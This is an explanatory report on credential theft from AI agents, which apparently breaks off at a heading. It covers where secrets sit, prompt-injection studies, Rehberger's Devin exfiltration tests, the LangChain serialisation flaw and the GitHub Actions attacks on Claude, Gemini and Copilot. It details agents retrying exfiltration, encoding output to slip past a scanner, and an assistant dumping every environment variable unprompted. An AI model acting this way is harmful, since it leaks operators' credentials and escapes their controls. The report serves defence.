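# How credentials are taken from AI agents: memory, environment variables and secret stores

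## What credentials an agent holds and how they can be taken

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a shell or a web browser, and runs in a loop to carry out a task. Companies use agents to fix bugs, answer customers and administer servers. Most of this work takes place in systems that require proof of identity, so agents need credentials such as passwords, tokens and API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to online services. An outsider who can get an agent to read hostile text can sometimes make it look up a credential and send it out, without breaking into the machine the agent runs on.

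The model in an agent only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does the rest. It runs the model's tool calls, approves commands and handles their output. When the model writes a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context window, which is the text the model can see at a given step. The model continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

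An agent that summarises support tickets needs a token to fetch them, but the model never needs to read that token. The harness sends a request to the company's helpdesk service with the token attached, the service returns the day's tickets, and the model reads them and writes a summary. Whether the model could read the token anyway depends on where the person who set up the agent put it.

Most such tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) object to the usual practice of supplying them through environment variables, local files or sockets, because the agent "can both use and reveal" the same credential. A conventional program uses a key as its code specifies, but a model can also copy the key into a tool call, paraphrase it or write it to a log if the text in its context leads it to.

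### Where a credential can lie

A credential is most exposed in the prompt. A user may paste a key into the chat, or a developer may write one into the system prompt, the instructions that open each session. The key is then in the model's context at every step, and anyone who can open the conversation history or the logs can read it.

A configuration file keeps the key out of the context window at first. But any program running under the same user account can normally open the file, including a shell command the agent issues. If a developer commits the file to a public code repository, anyone can read it. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, counted 23,770,171 hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) cite that count in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, but caution that a detected key did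 not necessarily still work.

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to the programs it launches. If the harness starts with a key in its environment, each command the agent runs inherits the key unless the harness removes it. The key doesn't enter the model's context until a command prints it.

Agent memory consists of records that an agent stores and retrieves in later steps or sessions. A key can end up there when the agent saves a conversation or an error message that contains one. Any later session that searches the same memory can retrieve the key, including another user's session if several users share the memory.

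When agents share state, meaning messages, files or records that several of them can read or write, every agent with access can read a credential stored there. An agent whose job is to read web pages may then be able to fetch a key that only the agent deploying the software needed.

A secret store is a service, such as HashiCorp Vault, that keeps credentials and releases them to authenticated programs. Anyone who can log in can read whatever the login permits, so the credentials' safety depends partly on where the login details are kept. For AppRole, a Vault login method for programs, these details are a RoleID and a SecretID. Attackers can also breach the store itself. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed on 1 June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their hosted applications. Kenney and colleagues note that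 the disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

A metadata endpoint is a local address on a cloud machine that gives programs running there information and temporary credentials, so nobody has to store a key there. Any program on the machine that can reach the address may be able to request these credentials, which can include the agent's shell or a tool for fetching web pages.

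A secret can move from one of these places to another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, trace many leaks to agent frameworks that feed whatever a program prints into the context window. A print statement that a developer added for debugging can therefore send a key from an environment variable to the model.

### Why hostile text can steer an agent

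In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. Without needing any access to the recruiter's system, one candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

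David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote the piece in December 2025 for security professionals who assumed they had met this problem before. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page become a single sequence of tokens, which here means the fragments of words that a model processes, not access tokens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) states that the same layers of the model process the whole sequence, with no hard boundary inside it.

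Developers use tags to mark which parts of the sequence are the user's words and which are a tool's output, and companies train models to give the user's words more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how a model represents text internally. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran a probe on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The scores depended much more on a passage's style than on its tags. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with tags that falsely attributed them to the user.

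The same researchers built an agent with a shell and a local file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload the file. An instruction posing as an ordinary user command worked in 0 to 2% of cases, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. When the page also imitated the style of the model's own reasoning, 56% to 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The models date from 2025, and their successors may well resist this trick. The more durable result is that, across 1,000 attempts at exfiltration (moving data to a place the attacker can read), success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most.

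David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens, the lists of numbers by which a model represents them, so that data and instructions look different from the start. The resulting models separated the two better without losing performance, and they also did better on injection benchmarks. This makes injection less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out, so it isn't enough to protect a secret. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

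The success rate of prompt injection varies widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually cannot do.

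More recent tests measure how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July 2026 rates of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a later tracker by the testing company Gray Swan, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%. In a narrower test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

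For the owner of a credential, the relevant measure is the success rate over many attempts, because anyone can file 15 support tickets and the key has to leak only once. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.002)^15, or about 3%. The measured rate was 2.0%, which is not far below that.

### What a thief needs

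An agent can follow a hostile instruction without losing a credential. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", applies this warning to private data of any kind. For credentials, the conditions are that the agent can read the secret, that hostile text can steer the agent, and that the agent can send the secret out.

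People tend to underrate the condition that the agent can send data out. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the agent shows the user, since clicking it sends whatever data its address contains. One of his examples is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Through this one tool, an agent could read public issues that anyone could have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed changes to code) where the private material would be visible.

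Willison observes that when researchers report such a case, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the route through which the data could leave. This works better for a finished product with a known list of tools than for an agent someone assembles from parts, because each added tool may open another route. The fix also leaves the agent able to read the secret and vulnerable to hostile instructions. The three conditions don't have to hold at the same time, either. An agent with memory can read a key on Monday and still have it in memory when it encounters hostile text on Thursday.

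Of the three, steering is the hardest for an operator to eliminate, given the test results above. Ordinary software can control whether a secret is readable and where the agent can send data.

### Stealing a credential and misusing it

An attacker can copy a credential and use it elsewhere, or leave it in place and have the agent act with it. The second approach has fewer requirements. The agent doesn't need to be able to read the secret, because the harness attaches it to the request, and the attacker doesn't need a way to send data out if the goal is only to change or delete something. In one scenario of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the attack copied no credentials. A hidden instruction in a marketing email told an assistant to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary. Contestants also had to keep the final answer free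 of any sign of the attack, so the user in a successful run saw an ordinary summary of the inbox.

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should limit what the deputy can do, because they cannot rely on it to recognise whom it is serving. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security vendor Ox Security describes the attacker's advantage in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

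An attacker who misuses a credential through the agent can do only what the agent's tools allow, and only while hostile text keeps reaching the agent. A thief who has the bearer token can use it from any computer the service accepts to do everything it permits, including operations the agent's tools never offered. Revoking the token ends the thief's access, but it stops misuse only until the operator issues the agent a new token with the same powers, which an attacker can exploit through another hostile email.

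### One token through five stages

Kenney and colleagues describe the exposure of a credential as a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a vault for agents' credentials, and they use the chain to argue for that product. The chain is still a sound description of how a secret travels, even without the product. To illustrate it, suppose the ticket-summarising agent now also posts replies to customers. Its helpdesk token can read, answer and export every ticket the company has ever received, and expires after a year.

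Introduction is when a reusable secret enters a message, prompt template, source file, tool definition or similar place. In this example, a developer writes the token into the harness's configuration file, and the harness loads it into an environment variable each time it starts. The agent works, and no attacker is involved yet.

In the propagation stage, the secret spreads into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. For example, when the helpdesk service rejects a request, the tool prints an error that contains the full request, including the token. The harness adds the error to the context window and writes it to a log. The agent also saves the error to its memory, where it keeps notes on failures to avoid repeating them. The developer fixes the fault but doesn't know that the token is now in the conversation history, the log and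 the agent's memory, as well as in the configuration file and the environment variable.

The trigger is whatever causes disclosure or misuse. Kenney and colleagues list direct and indirect prompt injection, extraction of the system prompt, malicious tool responses and ordinary model error. Model error requires no attacker. For example, the agent might have quoted the old error message to a customer who asked why a reply came late. In this case, a week later, an attacker files a ticket telling the agent to look up recent connection failures and include the details in its answer. The agent retrieves its note and posts the reply, which the attacker receives as the ticket's author.

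All three conditions for theft held. The agent could read the token in its memory, the ticket steered it, and it could send the token out through the reply function, which the company had installed on purpose. A firewall that blocked every unfamiliar address would not have stopped this, because the agent contacted only the helpdesk. The chain has no separate stage for the secret leaving, which happens here between trigger and execution, and this gap matters to defenders.

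In the execution stage, the token's privileges determine the damage. Kenney and colleagues mention reading, writing, deleting, publishing, consuming computing power and lateral movement (using one system to get into the next). The attacker exports the whole archive of tickets. Some customers have written their own passwords into their complaints, and these give the attacker access to more accounts. If the developer had requested a token that could read only the current day's tickets, the attacker would have got only those.

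Persistence means that a long-lived bearer token keeps working outside the agent, the session and the company that issued it. Suppose a hostile ticket gets an agent to include a token valid for one year in its reply. The company can delete the ticket, wipe the agent's memory and switch the agent off, but the attacker's copy will work until the token expires or someone revokes it. Someone will revoke it only after realising that the reply contained the token.

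Kenney and colleagues distinguish the first two stages of their chain, which a designer can eliminate, from the execution stage, which remains. If no reusable credential ever enters the model's context or the part of the machine that the agent can inspect, most of the copies are never made. They ran a small test of their own vault to show that this can work. But an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised and destructive operation. Even with the token out of reach, the attacker's next ticket could tell the agent to paste another customer's correspondence into its reply, or to close every open complaint. The helpdesk would accept the requests as valid, and the company would have no stolen token to revoke.

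## Coding agents that read their own environment variables

The helpdesk token in the earlier example reached the agent's memory because a tool printed it in an error. A coding agent can expose a key without such an accident because it has a shell, where one standard command prints every environment variable and its value.

### How a command inherits the keys

When one program starts another, the operating system gives the new process (a running copy of a program) a block of names and values. Unless the parent process changes it, this block is a copy of the parent's. NoxKey, a vendor of a secrets-handling tool, traces how a payment key is passed this way from a developer's shell to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then to the processes Claude Code launches.

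Each process has its own copy of the environment variables, so deleting one inside a command doesn't remove it from the harness. The next command the harness starts will normally inherit it.

The operating system checks permissions when a program opens a file, but not when it reads its own environment. All the variables sit in the process's memory, and none can be restricted to one part of the program, such as the database client. A command that needs a harmless setting, such as the user's language, also receives any payment key stored there. On Linux, a process can normally also read the starting environment of other processes under the same user account. A harness that removes a key from its commands' environment but keeps it in its own may still expose it, unless a sandbox separates the commands from the harness.

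Developers adopted environment variables largely to keep keys out of source code, and they work well for that. But storing keys this way assumes that the developer has chosen which programs will run, as does giving secrets to build runners, the machines that automatically test code changes. An agent's model instead writes commands as it works, sometimes after reading text that a stranger wrote.

Code can refer to an environment variable by name, so the model doesn't need to see the value, but agents don't always write it that way. NoxKey asked two coding agents, Cursor and Claude Code, to write a payment integration while a key was set in the shell. In roughly one attempt in three, the agent put the actual key into the code. This is a vendor's rough figure for particular versions. Once someone commits a file containing a key, the key stays in the project's history even if a later commit removes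 it.

Some harnesses can filter the environment variables they pass on. *Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, that limits which ones the agent can see. Filtering works for keys the task doesn't require, such as the one the harness uses to pay for the model. If the task is to run tests against a live database, some command has to receive the database password, and the agent can usually write a command that prints it.

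### A bug report that took Devin's secrets

Devin is a coding agent made by Cognition. It runs on its own cloud virtual machine, with a shell and a browser, and users give it tasks through a web chat or Slack. In April 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether hostile text could make it leak its users' credentials. He published the results on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* and two companion posts. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison dates the series to 6, 7 and 8 August 2025.

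The credentials were stored in Devin's built-in secrets manager, where users could enter API keys and passwords for Devin to use. Cognition encrypted the stored secrets, but according to its documentation from January 2025, an application in a Devin session could read a configured secret like a normal environment variable. Encryption therefore protected the secrets from someone who copied the stored data, but not from a command running inside the session.

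Rehberger planted instructions in a GitHub issue, a bug report on the code-hosting site, that appeared to be about a runtime error. Then, acting as the user, he asked Devin to investigate the latest open issue. That is a routine request, and on a public project a stranger may well have filed the latest issue. Devin began following the planted instructions. Its first attempts to send its environment variables to Rehberger's server produced errors, so it changed the command and tried again until the server received them.

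Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes another test by Rehberger with the same result. This time the issue mentioned a support tool on another website. Devin visited the site, followed a download link and tried to run the program, but the file lacked permission to execute. Devin opened another terminal, added the permission and ran the file. The program then connected to Rehberger's server and gave him remote control of the machine.

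A conventional exploit often fails if it contains a mistake. In these tests, the attacker only had to supply a goal, because the agent debugged the attack as it would any other task. Developers want a coding agent to persist through errors, so a vendor can't simply train this behaviour away.

Watching the session is also a weak safeguard. Devin tended to cancel the downloaded program soon after starting it, so Rehberger set his server to send commands as soon as a connection opened. He reports that this could extract secrets within a few milliseconds, too quickly for a person to press stop.

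### The routes out of Devin

The shell offered the most direct route. Devin's machine had unrestricted internet access by default, so a shell command could send data to any address. The values of environment variables can pass to the network this way without entering the model's context window, so a filter that removes secrets from the model's input would not catch them.

Devin could also leak secrets through its browser, by opening an attacker's web address with the secrets appended. In Rehberger's demonstration, it listed the environment variables and wrote a Python script to encode them correctly before opening the page. In a variation, it pasted tokens for Slack and Jira, a work-tracking service, into a third-party website. These tokens could have given a thief access to a company's internal conversations and plans.

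Devin's chat window could leak secrets without Devin's machine contacting the attacker. When a reply contains an image link, the chat page normally fetches the image from the linked address. Rehberger got Devin to write an image link with environment variables in the address, and the request for the image sent them to his server. Such a request ordinarily comes from the user's own browser, so it would not pass through a firewall around the agent's machine.

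Rehberger's attempt to leak a secret through Slack only partly worked. Chat services often fetch a preview of any link someone posts, so if the link contains a secret and points to an attacker's server, the preview request sends the secret there without a click. Rehberger had Devin post such a link with the secret encoded in invisible characters, but no preview request arrived. He concluded that Cognition must have disabled previews for Devin's messages. When he clicked the link himself, his browser sent the hidden text. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI, lists link previews among the demonstrated leaks, but Rehberger's account contradicts this.

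The last route used a tool, described in Devin's system prompt, that gives a program on Devin's machine a public web address so that a user can try out an unfinished website. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a hostile page contained instructions for Devin to start a web server that offered the machine's files, publish it with this tool, and send the address to the attacker through an image link. Devin refused at first but complied after Rehberger split the instructions between two pages, so that neither contained the whole attack. This method exposes files rather than environment variables, but developers often keep keys in files too.

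Rehberger's slides for a December talk, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), list five ways to get data out of Devin: images, the shell, the web, integrations and the port tool. Cognition had already closed one path, the Slack preview, but this made little difference to an attacker who could still use the others.

### Cognition's response and later changes

Rehberger reported the flaws to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but, according to Embrace The Red, didn't answer several later questions about a fix. He published the flaws after more than 120 days. His recommendations included blocking outbound connections by default, refusing to load images from untrusted sites, and having users approve sensitive operations in a separate step outside the chat, where hostile text couldn't influence the approval.

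Cognition has since narrowed how Devin supplies secrets. According to its April 2026 documentation, Devin gives each secret to the specific commands and tools that need it, types it directly into web pages, and binds it as an environment variable for shell commands when necessary. This should stop an unrelated command from printing every key. But if the model decides which commands need a secret, an attacker can write a bug report that presents the theft as a debugging step that needs the key.

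Administrators can also restrict where a session connects. Cognition's *Security Profiles* describes an allowlist of destinations that covers shell commands, browsing, package installation and scripts. A company can apply a profile to the whole organisation, one automation or a single session, and enterprises can enforce a minimum that nobody lower in the organisation can loosen. For attacks through the shell and the browser, this is the control Rehberger asked for. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, also treats outbound network controls as mandatory for agents.

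The allowlist is optional, however, and Rehberger had asked for blocking by default. Even when it is on, a coding agent usually has to reach GitHub, where it could post a key in a public comment for an attacker to read. Profiles can reduce this risk by also restricting git access and GitHub credentials. The allowlist applies only to the session's machine, so the chat page would need its own restriction on images that load in the user's browser.

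Cognition doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Rehberger or said which of his routes it has closed. Adversa AI says in an undated profile that outbound access is open by default and that Devin hides secrets only in the chat display. But it cites Rehberger's 2025 tests and reports none of its own, so the profile doesn't show whether the attacks still work. It seems that customers can now block several of the routes, but that nobody has publicly shown the default product to be safe from them.

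### A leak with no attacker

Rehberger warned Cognition that Devin could also leak secrets without prompt injection. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), on TechRadar, reports such a case from November 2026, in which a coding assistant exposed production passwords and HR tokens during routine code review. Over three weeks, the assistant read an entire configuration file in 10 sessions. When the file was missing, it read all the environment variables on the computer instead.

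Nobody had planted an instruction. An agent looking for one setting can print a whole file with a very short command, which is easier than extracting a single line because it doesn't need to know the line's name. But printing the file puts every password in it into the context window. The missing file then led the agent to look for another source of the information, as the errors had in Rehberger's tests, and the environment was an obvious place to try. Removing the secrets from the file would have achieved little while the same machine had live passwords in its environment.

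The behavior repeats because each new session starts with a new context window, so a warning given on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless the harness saves it and loads it again. Udinmwen attributes the problem to agents' lack of institutional memory. A written rule loaded in every session would help, but the model could still fail to follow it. File permissions or a filtered environment would work regardless of what the model did.

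The account comes from NordLayer's *AI security solutions* business, which sells companies a product for monitoring and controlling their employees' use of AI. NordLayer benefits when such incidents alarm people, and the story relies on its word. The headline comes from the assistant's admission that it had leaked secrets. That admission is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible confession from whatever is in its context and has no information about what happened to the data after the harness sent it on. Logs of the commands and network traffic would be much better evidence.

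An independent test by Roleke, a blogger, makes the behaviour believable. He planted realistic but fake secrets in six software projects and put a program between the coding agents and their model providers to record everything the agents sent. He then asked each agent to look around the code and help set the project up. Every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The agents sent only about one secret on average from one project, Canvas, although several were available, so the number depended partly on how a project was laid out.

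Roleke counts a secret as leaked when it reaches the model provider. This is a weaker definition than in Rehberger's tests, where the values reached a server standing in for an attacker's. Most coding agents use a model on someone else's computers, so anything that enters the context window leaves the company, including debug output that a harness passes to the model. The provider may never misuse a password it receives this way, but the company can't control who reads it there, so it is prudent to replace the password.

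### Reading the environment without a shell

Removing the shell would have prevented much of what happened in these cases, but not the flaw that GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) describes. LangChain is a widely used library of ready-made code for building agents and other applications around language models. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-68664, let specially crafted data make LangChain itself look up environment variables.

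Serialisation converts an object in memory into a form that a program can store or transmit. Deserialisation rebuilds the object. LangChain serialises messages and other objects, and labels its own objects with a reserved marker so it can recognise them when it loads them. One kind of marked object stands for a secret. It contains the name of an environment variable, and the loading function can replace the object with the variable's value. This lets a developer save an object that uses an API key without saving the key itself.

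The weakness was in dumps() and dumpd(), the functions that save data. Data from a user or a model can contain the same marker, either by chance or because an attacker put it there. The saving functions should have escaped the marker, altering it so that the loading function would treat it as ordinary content, but they left it unchanged. On loading, LangChain treated the attacker's data as one of its own objects, read the environment variable that the data named, and inserted the value.

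Prompt injection could supply that data. Besides the visible answer, a model's response has fields for additional information. GitHub calls these fields the most common route of attack, because hostile text can influence what the model puts there. Suppose an application summarises web pages and keeps a history of its messages. An attacker's page leads the model to produce a response with a false secret marker in one of these fields. When the application saves the response and later loads it, a real API key replaces the marker, even though the key was never in the model's input and the model issued no command.

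At that point the key is in the application's data, still on the same machine. GitHub's demonstration ends there, with the program displaying the value locally. To steal the key, the attacker needs the application to return the loaded data or send it somewhere. The flaw also let attackers use crafted data to create certain LangChain objects with settings they chose, and creating some of these objects could trigger network calls. GitHub notes that this worked only for classes in LangChain's approved packages.

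A researcher at the security company Cyata reported the flaw, which affected langchain-core, the framework's central package, in all versions before 0.3.81 and in versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. An application was exposed only if it also used a vulnerable pattern. GitHub lists twelve, including an older method of streaming events, a component for message history, and some caches and document stores. Several of these save and load data internally, so a developer could be exposed without calling the faulty functions directly.

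GitHub published the advisory on 23 December 2025 and rated the flaw critical. OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the score as 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives a score of 8.2 because NIST, unlike GitHub, does not assume that the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. GitHub and NIST agree that an attacker needs no account and no action by a user, and that the threat to confidential data is high.

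LangChain's maintainers fixed the flaw by making the saving functions escape the marker. They also changed the loading functions, which used to read secrets from the environment by default and now do so only if a developer turns this on. The new version restricts which objects these functions will create and, by default, blocks a type of template that can execute code. The maintainers accepted that these changes would break some existing applications in order to make the defaults safer. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) records a matching flaw in LangChain's JavaScript version.

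A developer who stopped updating after the December fix would still be vulnerable. OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026), published on 8 May 2026, describes older parts of the framework that still allowed attackers' data to create too wide a range of objects. According to GitLab, the release that fixed this also closed another path by which crafted data could avoid the escaping. Intruder gives the corrected versions as 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. Automatic secret loading is now off by default, which should limit the damage if data gets past the escaping.

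This flaw resembles SQL injection more than prompt injection. LangChain treated data as its own instructions, but programmers could fix this in code so that the same input always gives the same safe result. The model may still produce hostile data, but the loader can now handle it as untrusted.

### Who triggered the read, and where the values went

| Case | What triggered the read | What read the environment | Where the values went |
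|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Hostile text in a bug report or web page | Commands that the model wrote | A server under the tester's control |
| NordLayer's account | A missing configuration file during ordinary work | The coding assistant | The assistant's context window and, with a hosted model, its provider |
| LangChain | Crafted data, possibly from a model's response | The framework's loading function | The application's own data, from which an attacker still had to retrieve them |

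A defence against one of these attacks can be useless against another. Better detection of prompt injection might have stopped the attacks on Devin, but in NordLayer's account there was no injection to detect. An outbound allowlist would block a transfer to an unknown server, but it would have to permit the connection to the model provider for the assistant to work. In a LangChain application, the stolen value could leave in an ordinary reply to the attacker, over a connection the operator had opened for customers.

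Requiring a person to approve shell commands also helps in only some of these cases. It could have interrupted Devin, and perhaps the assistant too, if the reviewer realised that a command for finding one setting would print them all. LangChain's loader ran no shell command, so there would have been nothing to approve.

In all of these cases, the process that read the environment had live credentials in it. Removing a credential from that environment protects it whether the read comes from an attacker's instruction, an agent's shortcut or a bug in a library. Operators can already filter out keys that the task doesn't use without losing anything. Any key the task needs has to be available somewhere, so its permissions and lifetime still matter.

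## Code-review agents in GitHub Actions

Devin read Rehberger's hostile bug report only after he had asked it to. Many projects on GitHub instead use GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, to start an agent automatically whenever someone opens a pull request or files an issue. The agent runs on a machine that already holds the project's keys, often with nobody watching.

### Why secrets and strangers' text meet on a runner

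A workflow is a file in a project that lists the steps to run and the events that start them. When one of these events occurs, GitHub gives the job to a runner, usually a virtual machine that exists only for that job. The runner downloads the project's code and carries out the steps. Developers mostly use runners to test changes and publish releases.

Some of these steps need credentials. A release step has to log in to the registry where users download the software, and an agent needs an API key for its model. The project's maintainers store these secrets in the repository's settings, and the workflow passes them to a step, commonly as environment variables. GitHub also gives every job a temporary token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets the job read the repository and, if the token's permissions allow, post comments or change code. Unlike a model key, this token normally expires when the job ends,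 so a thief has to use it quickly.

An outsider who wants to propose code to a public project on GitHub makes a copy of the repository, called a fork, changes it and opens a pull request from there. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that such a pull request starts, because the outsider's code could print them. But an automated reviewer needs a model key to review these pull requests, so some maintainers use a trigger called pull_request_target, which allows access to secrets. On most public projects, anyone with a GitHub account can also file an issue, and a workflow that starts when they do can use the project's secrets because it runs the maintainers' code.

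This arrangement was reasonable as long as the workflow only sorted or labeled issues. An agent with a shell may act on an issue's text, so an outsider can get it to run commands in the environment that holds the secrets without contributing any code.

### Comment and Control

*Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks of this kind on three widely used agents. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The title plays on "command and control", the term for the server an attacker uses to send orders to hijacked machines and collect what they steal. Guan needed no such server because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys.

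Claude Code Security Review, which examines pull requests for security flaws, inserted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end the title section of the prompt, then continued with his own instructions. The harness had started Claude without restricting its tools, and Claude's process inherited all the environment variables.

In his first test, Guan had Claude run a harmless command and report the result as a "security finding". Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, for The Register, that Guan submitted this in October 2025 and Anthropic asked whether the method could also reach access tokens or its API key. The method also got Claude to list the running processes with their environments, pick out the Anthropic API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN, and include them in its findings, which the action posted as a comment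 on the pull request.

The attacker only had to read the comment to get the keys, which were also visible to anyone else looking at the pull request. Lyons notes, however, that the attacker could then change the title to something like a typo fix, close the pull request and delete the comment. The keys also appeared in GitHub's log of each run. Guan considers the log the stealthier route, since users rarely open these logs and the theft leaves nothing in the conversation.

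Gemini CLI Action works on issues, and its prompt included the issue's title, body and comments. The researchers put hostile instructions in the issue's title and stronger ones in the comments. One comment contained a fake section labelled as trusted content, which appeared in the prompt after the real section for additional content. This overrode Gemini's safety instructions, and Gemini posted its own API key as a public comment on the issue. The result is unsurprising given the earlier tests of role tags.

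### How Copilot's three extra defences failed

GitHub had protected Copilot better. When someone assigns Copilot an issue, it opens a pull request with a fix. GitHub removed sensitive variables from the environment of Copilot's shell, scanned its changes for secrets before they left the machine, and restricted its network connections with a firewall, but Guan got past all three protections in a single attack.

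He filed an issue with a short visible request to debug something and hid further instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub keeps in the underlying text but doesn't display. A maintainer would see only the harmless request. Once the maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, it received both the request and the hidden instructions.

The environment filter applied only to the shell. The program that started the shell and a separate process running an MCP server both kept the full set of variables, and on this machine the shell could read both environments. Copilot obtained four credentials from the MCP server's process, including a GitHub access token and a token for Copilot's own service.

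The scanner looked for the prefixes that GitHub tokens begin with. The hidden instructions told Copilot to encode the output, so the scanner found no match. The firewall allowed connections to GitHub because an agent that opens pull requests has to send its changes there. Copilot saved the encoded list as a 158 KB file, committed it and opened a pull request. The attacker could then download the file from the pull request and decode it.

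The Claude and Gemini actions leaked the keys in comments, and Copilot leaked them in a committed file. All three agents needed these channels for their ordinary work. A workflow for Claude or Gemini can start as soon as the stranger's pull request or issue appears, which is why Guan calls the attack proactive. The Copilot attack required more from the victim, because someone had to assign the issue to Copilot first.

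These attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The Claude attack would fail if it came through a pull request from a fork and the repository kept GitHub's default of withholding secrets from such requests. Guan says that some repositories use more permissive triggers, but does not say how many. He warns that a successful attack can reach any secret in the runner's environment, including those unrelated to the agent.

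### How the vendors responded

Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used to list processes and added a warning to the action's documentation. Guan objects that another ordinary command reads the same data. He recommends that operators allow only the few tools a reviewer needs, because someone can always find a command that a list of forbidden ones leaves out.

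Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then sent GitHub the environment filter, which he had recovered from Copilot's published code, as proof that the company had meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the exposure "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

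None of the three published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier that lets software tools warn users of a known flaw. Many projects pin an action to one version so that an update can't change its behaviour unexpectedly. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, those users had little reason to update. Lyons asked all three for comment and got no answer.

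Anthropic's documentation warns that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that projects should use it only on pull requests they trust. At least one later account attributes this warning to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests of that model, but Lyons quotes it from the action's documentation. *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's announcement that accompanied the system card, describes the model as better than Opus 4.6 at resisting prompt injection. This need not contradict the warning, which is about a tool that gave the model strangers' text, a shell and credentials, not about how often the model follows hostile instructions.

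### Three rounds of patches to Claude Code Action

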